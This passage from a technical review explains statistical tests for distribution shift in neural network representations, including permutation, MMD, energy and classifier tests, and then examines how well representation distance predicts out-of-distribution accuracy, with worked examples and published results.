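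These are good arguments against relying on p-values alone, but they don't excuse most of the papers that omit them. A researcher who prefers effect sizes should still report how uncertain they are, and papers without tests often leave that out too. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 medical segmentation papers and found that more than half did not assess variability at all and only one gave confidence intervals. A confidence interval for how much separation falls "in networks of this kind" also requires several networks, just as a test does, so a study with one checkpoint per architecture can't provide either.

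The objection also applies mainly to null hypotheses that nobody believes. But separation could easily have no relation to OOD accuracy across networks, and the measure could easily give the same result on a random network. *Dead Salmons* identifies the hard cases as those where an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. An effect size alone would not catch these cases, so a comparison with the right null is needed.

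Such tests can be run on a large scale. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) trained image classifiers on four datasets with several training methods, and tested whether the geometry of a network's last layer is related to which OOD detectors work best on it. They used a Mantel test, which correlates two tables of pairwise distances between the same items, then shuffles the items in one table to see how strong a correlation arises by chance. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, with p-values of 0.002 or less. They then used the geometry of one type of network to choose detectors for another type, and compared this method with simpler ways of choosing. After correction for multiple comparisons, 65 of 66 tests favoured the geometric choice. It also cut the average shortfall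 from the best available detector by 55–80%, relative to always using the strongest single detector.

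## How can one test whether two sets of representations differ?

If ID and OOD representations follow the same distribution ($P = Q$), the labels "ID" and "OOD" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give distances much like the observed one. A permutation test checks whether this is so. It works with any of the distances already defined:

1. Compute the distance $T$ between the ID and OOD representations.
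2. Pool the representations, shuffle the labels while keeping the two group sizes fixed, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat this $B$ times, and count the number $b$ of shuffles that give a distance of at least $T$.
4. Report $p = (b+1)/(B+1)$.

For example, suppose a layer has one unit, which takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four ID inputs and 5, 6, 7 and 8 on four OOD inputs. The means are 2.5 and 6.5, a difference of 4. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight values as ID. Only the observed split and its reverse give a difference of 4 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. This count covers every split, including the observed one, so nothing needs to be added to it. With 100 inputs on each side, there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ splits, so a researcher has to draw a random sample of them.

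For random draws, the ones added in step 4 stand for the observed labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that the more obvious formula, $b/B$, rejects true null hypotheses too often. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, it rejects them 9.5% of the time. The error shrinks as the number of shuffles grows, but it is still serious when someone runs many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any effect, and those p-values will stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing.

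*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves that the add-one test is valid if the shuffles form a group, meaning that the set contains the inverse of every shuffle and the combination of any two. Ordinary relabelling meets this condition. "Balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes exactly half its members from each old one, do not, because two in a row can restore the original labels, and that arrangement is not balanced. Balanced shuffles produce too many false positives, although they seem a sensible way to mix the data thoroughly.

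### Inputs that come in groups

Now suppose that the eight values came from four patients: 1 and 2 from the first, 3 and 4 from the second, and so on. Values from the same patient tend to be similar, and in the real data they always share a label, so the shuffle must keep them together. There are then six ways to choose the two ID patients. Two of them give a difference of 4, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With two patients in each group, the p-value can't be smaller than this, even with 10,000 images from each patient. The minimum is 2/20 with three patients in each group, and 2/70 again with four.

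The right way to shuffle the labels depends on how the researcher collected the data, as *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) explains. If each patient supplies one ID image and one OOD image, perhaps from an old scanner and a new one, the shuffles should swap labels within patients. With four patients there are 16 possible labellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. With six patients it is 2/64, or 0.031. Ismalej and colleagues compared clean and perturbed copies of the same digits, which are also matched pairs, and shuffling labels freely across all the images would ignore that pairing.

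Ignoring groups can produce many false positives even when the values within each group are only slightly alike. Suppose differences between patients account for 10% of the variance in an activation, and each of many patients supplies 50 images, either all ID or all OOD. A standard comparison of means that treats the images as independent will reject a true null hypothesis about 42% of the time. A permutation test that shuffles images without regard to patient has the same problem. *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020) also warns that the t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test produce too many false positives on clustered data.

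Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, give a real example from brain imaging. They looked for links between body size and cortical thickness or area in scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, they found four small regions with apparently significant links. When they shuffled only in ways that respected the families, none of the four was significant. Restricted shuffling has slightly less power, as their simulations showed, so it could have missed a real link, but free shuffling was not valid for these families.

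Winkler and colleagues allow two groups to be swapped only if they have the same size and internal structure. A researcher with 40 images from one patient and 60 from another could draw 40 from each to match the sizes. Data can also be grouped in two ways, for example by hospital and by scanner. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) describes a test that shuffles only within each combination of the two. This test doesn't work if all images from the same hospital and scanner have the same label, because shuffling them then changes nothing.

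The problem is obvious in medical data, but it is also common elsewhere. Frames from one video form a group, as do crops of one photograph and questions written from one template.

### MMD and energy tests

The difference between two means is a poor statistic for representations, because the clouds can differ in spread or shape while their centres coincide. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel can in principle detect any difference. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, estimate its square from $n$ ID representations $x_i$ and $m$ OOD representations $y_j$ as

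$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2_u = \bar k_{\text{ID}} + \bar k_{\text{OOD}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $\bar k_{\text{ID}}$ is the average similarity over all pairs of different ID points, $\bar k_{\text{OOD}}$ is the same average for the OOD points, and $\bar k_{\text{cross}}$ is the average of $k(x_i,y_j)$ over all $nm$ pairs with one point from each group.

The first two averages leave out each point's similarity to itself because including it would push the estimate upwards. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but it can be negative when the distributions are equal or nearly so. The groups can differ in size. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that a simpler formula for groups of equal size has slightly higher variance and depends on the order of the points.

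Gretton and colleagues showed that when $P = Q$, the estimate multiplied by the total sample size approaches an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, shifted to have mean zero. The weights depend on the unknown distribution $P$, so the threshold can't be looked up in a standard table. They also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these are very conservative. With 100 inputs on each side and a kernel that never exceeds 1, one such threshold requires an estimated MMD of 0.49, while the shift of half a standard deviation in the earlier worked example has an MMD of only 0.22. A permutation test sets its threshold from the data and avoids most of this loss of sensitivity. It also takes little computation, since a researcher can compute all the pairwise similarities once and then only add them up differently for each shuffle.

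The researcher must choose the kernel width before running the test. A width far below the typical distance between points makes nearly all similarities close to zero, while a width far above it makes the test do little more than compare means. The usual choice, known as the median heuristic, is the median distance between points in the pooled sample. The type of kernel also matters. Gretton and colleagues point out that a polynomial kernel of degree two misses any difference beyond the mean and variance, as does the Fréchet distance.

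An energy test replaces similarities with Euclidean distances and has no width to choose. On the eight values above, the unbiased energy distance is 4.67 for the observed split and −1.17 for the split that puts 1, 4, 5 and 8 against 2, 3, 6 and 7. Only the observed split and its mirror image reach 4.67, so the p-value is again 2/70. The test is most sensitive to shifts in location and overall spread. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) states that the general form of the energy distance, which uses other measures of distance in place of the Euclidean one, still has a population value of zero only when the two distributions are equal.

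That guarantee assumes unlimited data. For a fixed sample size, Gretton and colleagues show that no test can have high power against every possible difference. Draw 10,000 points from $P$, and let $Q$ be the distribution that picks one of these points at random. $P$ and $Q$ are different, but more than half the time a sample of 100 from $Q$ contains no repeats, so it looks exactly like a sample of 100 from $P$.

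### Why high dimension weakens these tests

If ID and OOD representations each have 512 dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and their means are one unit apart, the squared distance averages 1,024 between two ID points and 1,025 between an ID point and an OOD point. That difference of 1 is small compared with the standard deviation of individual squared distances, which is about 64. In one dimension, the averages would be 2 and 3, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4.

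A test needs more data when the representations have many dimensions. In one dimension, for example, 64 values from each set give 80% power to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. If the representation has 511 further coordinates that contain only noise, a test based on the distance between the two means needs roughly 700 points from each set for the same power. Changes in the correlations between units can be even harder to detect from distances, because the average squared distance between two points depends only on the means and the total variances, and in high dimensions most distances are close to their average. Real layers often vary mainly along a few directions, so the loss of power may be smaller than the number of units suggests.

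*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) traces the belief that these tests cope well with high dimension to two confusions. The first is between estimating the MMD and testing whether it is zero. The estimation error has a bound that does not grow with dimension, but the true MMD can shrink as dimensions are added, which makes it harder to distinguish from zero. The second comes from simulations in which added dimensions make the problem easier. Gretton and colleagues found that power held up well when the mean shifted by one unit in every coordinate, but with an OOD shift of this kind, each added dimension supplies new evidence.

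Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the KL divergence between the two distributions constant as the dimension grows, for example by shifting the mean in only one coordinate. Under this condition, the test's power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. The median heuristic worked best for Gaussian data, but much larger widths did better for data with heavier tails. Their definition of fairness is reasonable, but real shifts may not satisfy it. A change of camera, for example, might alter hundreds of units slightly, which is closer to the easier case where the divergence grows with dimension.

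### Classifier tests and learned kernels

A classifier can learn which directions distinguish the two sets. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) turn the proxy A-distance into a test. They pool equal numbers of ID and OOD points, train the classifier on a random part of the pool, and compute a p-value from its accuracy on the rest. If $P = Q$, no classifier can beat guessing, and the number of correct answers among the $n_{\text{te}}$ test points follows a $\text{Binomial}(n_{\text{te}}, 1/2)$ distribution.

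If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$ and the significance level is $\alpha$, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n_{\text{te}}} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \epsilon^2}}\right).$$

For the half-standard-deviation shift, the best possible classifier is right 59.9% of the time. By the formula, the classifier test then needs about 157 test points to reach 80% power, plus the training points. A plain comparison of means needed 128 points in total. A classifier test therefore uses more data than necessary when the researcher knows what kind of difference to expect.

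A classifier-based test does better when the difference is complicated. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to tell apart conference papers on different topics, using 138 to 394 test points. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of topics, while an MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. The researcher still has to divide the data sensibly between training and testing, because a flexible classifier can find subtler patterns but needs more training points, which leaves fewer for the test.

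Counting a classifier's right and wrong answers also discards information, since an answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead. These can be converted into an estimate of how much more likely each point is under one distribution than the other, so the result approximates a likelihood ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

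Unequal group sizes can invalidate a classifier test. With 9,500 ID inputs and 500 OOD inputs, a classifier that always answers "ID" is right 95% of the time, so the coin-toss calculation needs equal groups. Splitting one patient's images between the training and test parts can also invalidate the test, because the classifier can succeed by recognising the patient. All of a patient's images must therefore go into the same part, and the calculation must still count patients rather than images.

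A learned kernel combines the two approaches. The researcher trains a network to produce features in which the MMD is large relative to its noise, then runs the MMD test on those features using fresh data. If the kernel is $k(x,y) = f(x)f(y)$, where $f(x)$ is a classifier's output, the squared MMD is the squared difference between the average outputs on ID and OOD inputs. A learned kernel can recover power in high dimensions by ignoring directions that contain only noise, but it needs enough training data to find the directions in which the two sets differ.

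### Two errors that are specific to representations

If the training set is the ID reference, a test against OOD inputs can reject equality just because the network was trained on one set and not the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to those inputs, and the network may place them in tighter class clusters than new inputs from the same source. The network that Khaitan and Banerjee trained on randomly shuffled labels is an extreme case. Its representations of the images it had memorised and of new ones could look very different, even though both come from ImageNet.

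The ID reference should therefore consist of held-out inputs. To check the test procedure, a researcher can repeatedly split these inputs into random halves and run the complete test on them. About 5% of the runs should reject at the 0.05 level. An official test set is not always a safe reference. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found a significant difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open. The p-value for the sixes was $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, below the corrected threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. They compared the images' pixels, so a network's memorization of its training images can't explain the difference.

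Another error is to choose the kernel, classifier or layer using the same data as the test. Take a layer with 512 units and 100 inputs on each side. A linear classifier in 512 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any 200 points, whatever their labels. Even if the ID and OOD inputs came from the same source, the classifier would tell them apart with 100% accuracy on its training data, but with only about 50% accuracy on new inputs. Applied to the training accuracy, the coin-toss calculation would give a p-value of $1/2^{200}$.

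Sample splitting fixes this error. The researcher uses one part of the data to make every choice, freezes those choices, and runs the test on the other part, which leaves a smaller sample for the test. Alternatively, the researcher can repeat the whole process of choosing inside every shuffle, so that the choices are fitted to the shuffled data just as they were to the original data. Hemerik and Goeman's proof covers any test statistic, including one that involves training a classifier, but 1,000 shuffles then require 1,000 rounds of training. Picking the most favourable of many layers is the same error on a larger scale.

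Some choices, such as the median heuristic, need no separate sample. This heuristic sets the kernel width from the pooled data without using the labels, so the width is the same after every shuffle. Splitting the data does not fix the problem of using training inputs as the reference, because both halves would still consist of inputs the network was trained on.

### Experiments with image classifiers

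Rabanser and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these tests. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation, adversarial perturbations and the removal of images from one class, and measured how often each method detected the change at the 0.05 level. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of test images, and averaged the results over five random splits. They fitted each compression method on training data, then compared validation images with altered test images, which avoids both of the errors just described.

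| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the network's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell the two sets apart | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful method was one of the simplest. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the ID and OOD values of each of an ordinary image classifier's ten class probabilities. It then divides the significance level by ten to correct for running ten tests. The trained ID/OOD classifier did badly with few images, as expected, since it uses half its data for training.

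These averages hide large differences between shifts. Using class probabilities, the test detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. With just 20 images, it always detected the shift when the test set contained only images of the digit zero, some of them also rotated or translated. A failure to reject is therefore stronger evidence against some shifts than against others. A rejection also doesn't establish that a shift reduces accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets but judged it harmless to accuracy.

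Later work has moved towards tests with a more specific purpose. Betthauser, Chajewska and colleagues propose such tests in *Discovering Distribution Shifts using Latent Space Representations*. One sets its boundary by a performance criterion, so that it responds to shifts large enough to affect the model's performance. Another draws many subsamples from the two datasets and classifies each as ID or OOD.

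Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, apply a permutation test to groups of inputs. They turn each input into a short list of OOD scores, such as its distance to its five nearest training examples at a given layer. Their test statistic is the average distance between inputs within the same group, which should be unusually small if the groups differ. Each test compared samples of 100 inputs and used 3,000 shuffles. They trained networks on half the classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, then compared samples from all ten classes with samples from the training classes. Most comparisons were significant, except those within a class.

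They then tried 21 strains of bacteria from five species. Most comparisons between strains were significant, except when both strains belonged to the same species. They hoped for this pattern, but it applies only to these particular strains. Two of the species have only two strains each. A test of whether those two species differ in general has the same six possible splits as the four patients, so its minimum p-value is also 0.33, however many cells the microscope recorded. Jayawardana and colleagues also report the plain proportion of extreme shuffles, which can be zero, whereas the add-one formula would have given a minimum of 1/3,001.

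### Testing changes in a language model's answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single changed answer doesn't show that changing the prompt had an effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several answers to an original prompt and several to an altered one. They convert each answer into a vector with a separate embedding model and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, to compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between answers to the two prompts.

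Rauba and colleagues shuffle the model's answers and recompute all the similarities each time, rather than shuffling the similarity scores. One answer appears in many pairs, so the scores depend on one another and are not exchangeable. The answers are exchangeable by design when the change to the prompt has no effect, because the model generates each one independently. Image datasets seldom offer this guarantee. Rauba and colleagues also use the add-one p-value.

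In the main experiment, nine models answered a medical question with an added instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". Four medical roles were expected to leave the answers unchanged, and four other roles were expected to change them. GPT-4's answers changed significantly for two of the other roles and GPT-3.5's for three, and neither model's answers changed significantly for any medical role. The smaller models matched the expectation less closely. Gemma-2-9B's answers, for example, changed significantly for three medical roles and none of the others.

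The evidence for Rauba and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are less robust is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had the same result as GPT-3.5, with no significant changes for medical roles and three for other roles. Two other small models had no significant changes, so they were perfectly robust if robustness means that medical roles have no effect. Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, but at most two would remain significant after the correction for multiple testing that the paper recommends. The effect sizes also need a baseline, because a divergence between two finite samples is positive even when nothing has changed. Several effect sizes of 0.25 or more were not significant.

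Another experiment has a better design because it includes changes with known right answers. Altering a patient's name should not affect advice about heart disease, but altering the patient's cholesterol or diabetes status enough to change the risk level should. Rauba and colleagues report in a conference poster that, when they allowed false alarms on 5% of the irrelevant changes, the best of eight models, Mistral-7B, showed a detectable difference for 23% of the relevant ones. GPT-3.5 did so for 4%. Either the models often failed to adjust their advice or the test lacked the power to detect the adjustments, and the detection rates alone can't show which.

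### Tests of a single input

All of these tests ask whether two collections differ. An OOD detector faces another task, which is to decide whether one new input is unusual. The simplest way to get a valid p-value for this is the conformal method. Choose a score that is high for strange inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and compute it for $n$ held-out ID inputs. If $c$ of them score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is

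$$p = \frac{c+1}{n+1}.$$

This uses the same add-one formula, with held-out inputs in place of shuffles. It is valid if the new input is exchangeable with the held-out ones under the null hypothesis, so training inputs are again the wrong reference.

The two kinds of test can disagree. In the half-standard-deviation example, a single-input test that flags the highest 5% of ID values flags only about 13% of OOD values, but a dataset-level test with 1,000 values on each side would almost certainly detect the shift. Conversely, when a few very strange inputs are mixed into an ordinary dataset, a single-input test can flag them while a dataset-level test misses the change. With 100 test images, the best method of Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift 64% of the time when it affected every image, but only 25% when it affected one in ten. They suggest looking for individual outliers in such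 cases. Counting flagged inputs is no substitute for a dataset-level test, because 10,000 ordinary inputs tested at the 0.05 level will produce about 500 flags.

In some single-input tests, a small p-value is a reason to accept the input rather than reject it. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) takes the representation of a new input at every layer and finds its nearest neighbours among labelled validation inputs. It uses t-tests to check whether the neighbours from one class are closer on average than those from another, then combines the p-values across layers and classes. Because the layers are strongly dependent, it does this by doubling the average p-value, which is valid under any dependence. The null hypothesis is that no class is clearly nearer than the rest, so the system classifies the input if the p-value is small and the input also lies close enough to the region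 that the class occupies. If the p-value is large, the system abstains.

For a conformal outlier test, by contrast, a p-value of 0.01 is a reason to reject the input, so someone who compares the two methods by p-values alone could draw the opposite of the correct conclusion. The t-tests in p-DkNN also treat the distances as ordinary samples, although the method chose those neighbours because they were close. The doubling rule does not correct this, so it is safer to treat the p-values as scores to calibrate on held-out data than as exact probabilities.

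## Does a larger distance mean lower accuracy?

If a network's accuracy always fell as the ID–OOD gap grew, a researcher could use the gap to estimate accuracy on a new dataset without labelling it. This relationship concerns one fixed network tested on many datasets, so comparing networks requires different evidence.

Suppose that a representation has two coordinates. Two equally common classes have means of −1 and +1 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, and every variance is 1. The best classifier uses only the sign of the first coordinate, and it is right $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1% of the time. Now test this classifier on several OOD sets, taking the proxy A-distance from the best possible ID/OOD classifier:

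| OOD data | Squared Fréchet distance | Proxy A-distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ID | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Shifted by 3 along the second coordinate | 9 | 1.73 | 84.1% |
| Shifted by 1 along the first coordinate | 1 | 0.48 | 73.9% |
| Class means moved apart, to −2 and +2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 97.7% |
| Labels swapped | 0 | 0 | 15.9% |

The largest shift doesn't lower accuracy because the classifier ignores the second coordinate. The shift of 1 along the first coordinate centres one class on the decision boundary, so the classifier gets 50% of that class and 97.7% of the other right, for an average of 73.9%. When the classes move apart, both distances are positive and accuracy goes up. Swapping the labels doesn't change the inputs, so any distance between representations is zero. A complete swap is unlikely in practice, but milder versions are common, for example when a hospital changes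 its definition of a disease.

In real networks, representations can shift in many directions without changing the prediction. If a layer of 512 units feeds a linear output layer with ten classes, the predicted class depends on at most nine directions in that layer. Moving a representation along any of the other 503 directions changes all ten class scores by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same.

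### The domain-adaptation bound

Researchers often justify the link between distance and accuracy with a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in this form. For every classifier $h$ in a family $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \beta .$$

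Here $S$ is the source (ID) data, $T$ is the target (OOD) data, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate on each. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement can change from one dataset to the other. It is twice the largest such change over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. The last term, $\beta$, is the lowest sum of ID and OOD error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach.

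To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that reaches $\beta$. The OOD error of $h$ is at most the OOD error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on OOD data. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on ID data by at most half the divergence. On ID data, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $h$ and $h^*$ disagree at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

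For the two-class example, with straight-line boundaries as the family $\mathcal{H}$, the bound works out as follows:

| OOD data | ID error | Half the divergence | $\beta$ | Bound | True OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by 3 along the second coordinate | 0.159 | 0.866 | 0.317 | 1.342 | 0.159 |
| Shifted by 1 along the first coordinate | 0.159 | 0.242 | 0.375 | 0.776 | 0.261 |
| Labels swapped | 0.159 | 0 | 1 | 1.159 | 0.841 |

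The theorem holds in every case, but the bound is highest for the dataset on which the classifier loses no accuracy. Two of the three bounds are above 1, the maximum possible error rate, so they don't constrain the error.

Because this is an upper bound, a large distance allows a high error but doesn't imply one. A small distance guarantees that error rises little only if $\beta$ is also small, and $\beta$ depends on the OOD labels. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that $\beta$ cannot generally be estimated without test labels, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that even a divergence of zero may not be enough for good performance. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace $\beta$ in the bound with the error of one dataset's true labelling rule on the other dataset, but this error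 still depends on the OOD labels.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs two situations with identical OOD inputs but different labels, so any method that never sees OOD labels must behave the same way in both, however many inputs it has. Guarantees are possible only with an assumption about how the in-distribution and OOD data are related, such as *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not.

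People also use the bound to argue for training a network until its ID and OOD representations are close. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement* describes $\beta$ as a constant, which is true for fixed representations, but training that changes the representations can also change $\beta$. Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial training, for example, makes the features of two datasets hard to tell apart. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that $\beta$ was much higher for features trained this way than for features from an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-50. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the features that identify a dataset also carry information about the labels, so removing them to reduce the distance can increase $\beta$.

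### Significant shifts that hardly affect accuracy

A significance test doesn't fix this problem. Take again a shift of 0.02 standard deviations with 100,000 inputs on each side, this time along the first coordinate of the two-class example (measured against the spread of both classes together). The classifier relies on this coordinate. The test statistic for a difference in means is on average

$$z = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{2/100{,}000}} \approx 4.5,$$

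which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000008. Accuracy falls from 84.13% to 84.12%, or about ten extra mistakes in 100,000 inputs. Even with labels for all 100,000 OOD inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.12 percentage points, twelve times the size of the fall. So the test of representations gives overwhelming evidence of a shift whose effect on accuracy is too small to measure.

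### How well distance predicts accuracy in practice

Distance could still correlate usefully with accuracy on the datasets people meet in practice. The best-known evidence is the rank correlation of about −0.91 that Deng and Zheng found. They made their test sets from a single labelled set of digits or photographs. For each new set, they replaced the backgrounds and applied three randomly chosen transformations, such as rotation or a change of colour. The images kept their labels, so Deng and Zheng could compute the true accuracy on all 3,000 digit sets and 1,600 photograph sets.

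Deng and Zheng then fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy from Fréchet distance and tried it on real datasets. On photographs of house numbers, it predicted 26.3%, and the true accuracy was 25.5%. On Caltech, a collection of object photographs, it predicted 79.8%, but the true accuracy was 93.4%. Caltech had the lowest predicted accuracy of the three sets of object photographs and the highest true accuracy. They explain that its images have simple backgrounds and prominent objects, which makes them easy to classify but also very different from the cluttered training images. A small neural network that also received the mean and covariance of the representations came closer, predicting 89.4%, presumably because these also indicate the direction in which the data have moved.

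In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) argue that distance is an unreliable predictor of accuracy even for artificial corruptions. They tested one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C. Two of the corrupted sets had nearly the same Fréchet distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. Another two had MMDs of 87.63 and 88.35, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73%.

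These results are compatible with a strong correlation. Suppose distance and accuracy have a linear correlation of −0.91, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across datasets. Among datasets at the same distance, accuracy would still have a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{1-0.91^2}$, or about 6.2 points. If this remaining variation is normally distributed, about one in nine pairs of datasets at the same distance would differ by 14 points or more. Xie and colleagues picked out striking pairs, so their examples don't show that the overall correlation is weak. The examples still matter to a user with one new dataset, because they show how wrong a prediction for a single dataset can be.

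Guillory and colleagues tested whether a relationship learned on one type of shift also holds on another. For twelve ImageNet classifiers, they used synthetic corruptions to fit lines that predict the loss of accuracy from various distances. They compared these predictors with *average confidence*, the mean probability that a network gives to its chosen class, and with the *difference of confidences*, the average confidence on ID data minus that on OOD data. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

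| Prediction based on | Other synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy alone | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | more than 9.2 | more than 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The Fréchet distance tied for first place at predicting accuracy on new synthetic shifts, but did worse than average confidence on natural ones. The proxy A-distance was barely better than assuming no loss of accuracy. Every method did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to make classifiers fail. Even the difference of confidences was off by 29 points there after Guillory and colleagues refitted it on natural shifts.

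For language models, Kashyap and colleagues found weaker relationships. The proxy A-distance's correlation with the fall in performance was 0.48 for tagging parts of speech, 0.43 for finding names and 0.54 for classifying the sentiment of reviews. Cosine distance, a popular choice, had correlations of 0.02, 0.22 and −0.01. The highest correlation for any task was 0.72, for sentiment, and it came from a measure that compares word frequencies in the two sets of texts without a neural network. The choice of kernel changed the MMD's correlation on the naming task from 0.22 to 0.50. The 130 pairings reuse the same few domains and combine results from networks trained on different domains, so they are not independent and do not cleanly test one fixed network.

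More recent work has found that a larger distance can go with fewer errors. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) studies networks that detect faults on power lines, each trained on data from one protective relay and tested on another. Over 56 pairs of relays, the MMD between fault-free recordings had a correlation of −0.38 with the rate of false alarms. The paper suggests that a network which calls nearly everything a fault may map those recordings into a compact region, making the MMD small even though the network is failing. As the paper notes, the pairs share relays and come from a single seed, so −0.38 is not a precise estimate, but it is evidence against a general rule that a larger distance means more errors. In *DAUPNet* (2026), on outlining objects in images, satellite photographs of roads were closer to the training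 data than skin images were (an MMD of 0.38 versus 0.45), yet performance was much lower on the roads.

### Why the results disagree

Deng and Zheng's test sets all come from the same original images, keep the original labels, and differ mainly in which transformations were applied and how strongly. A harsher transformation moves the representations further and makes the images harder to recognise, so distance and error rise together. Natural datasets can differ in subject, style, camera, class proportions and labelling rules at once, and each of these may affect distance and accuracy differently.

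The two-class example reproduces the pattern. If a researcher makes many OOD sets by shifting the data different amounts along the first coordinate, accuracy falls as distance rises, with a rank correlation of exactly −1. A curve fitted to these sets predicts 51.1% accuracy for a shift of 3. If the next dataset is shifted by 3 along the second coordinate instead, that prediction is 33 percentage points too low, because the dataset comes from a different family of shifts. The correlation in the original sets is still real, and a significance test would confirm it.

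Fréchet distance also discards information about classes. In *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2023) group the ID representations into clusters and count how many inputs from each dataset fall nearest to each cluster's centre. They compare the two sets of proportions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and report that this measures the difficulty of a test set better than the Fréchet distance or MMD. Xie and colleagues use only the OOD inputs, which they group by predicted class, and measure how far apart the groups' centres are. On CIFAR-10-C, this score accounted for about 97% of the variation in accuracy. How compact each group was did not track accuracy, although people often look for compact clusters in plots.

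These measures probably do better because they are closer to what the classifier does with the representations. Both would still miss swapped labels, because neither uses the true labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many current methods estimate OOD accuracy directly, without measuring distance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews several. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to labelled ID inputs that resemble the OOD inputs, then computes the weighted accuracy. This and many similar methods assume covariate shift.

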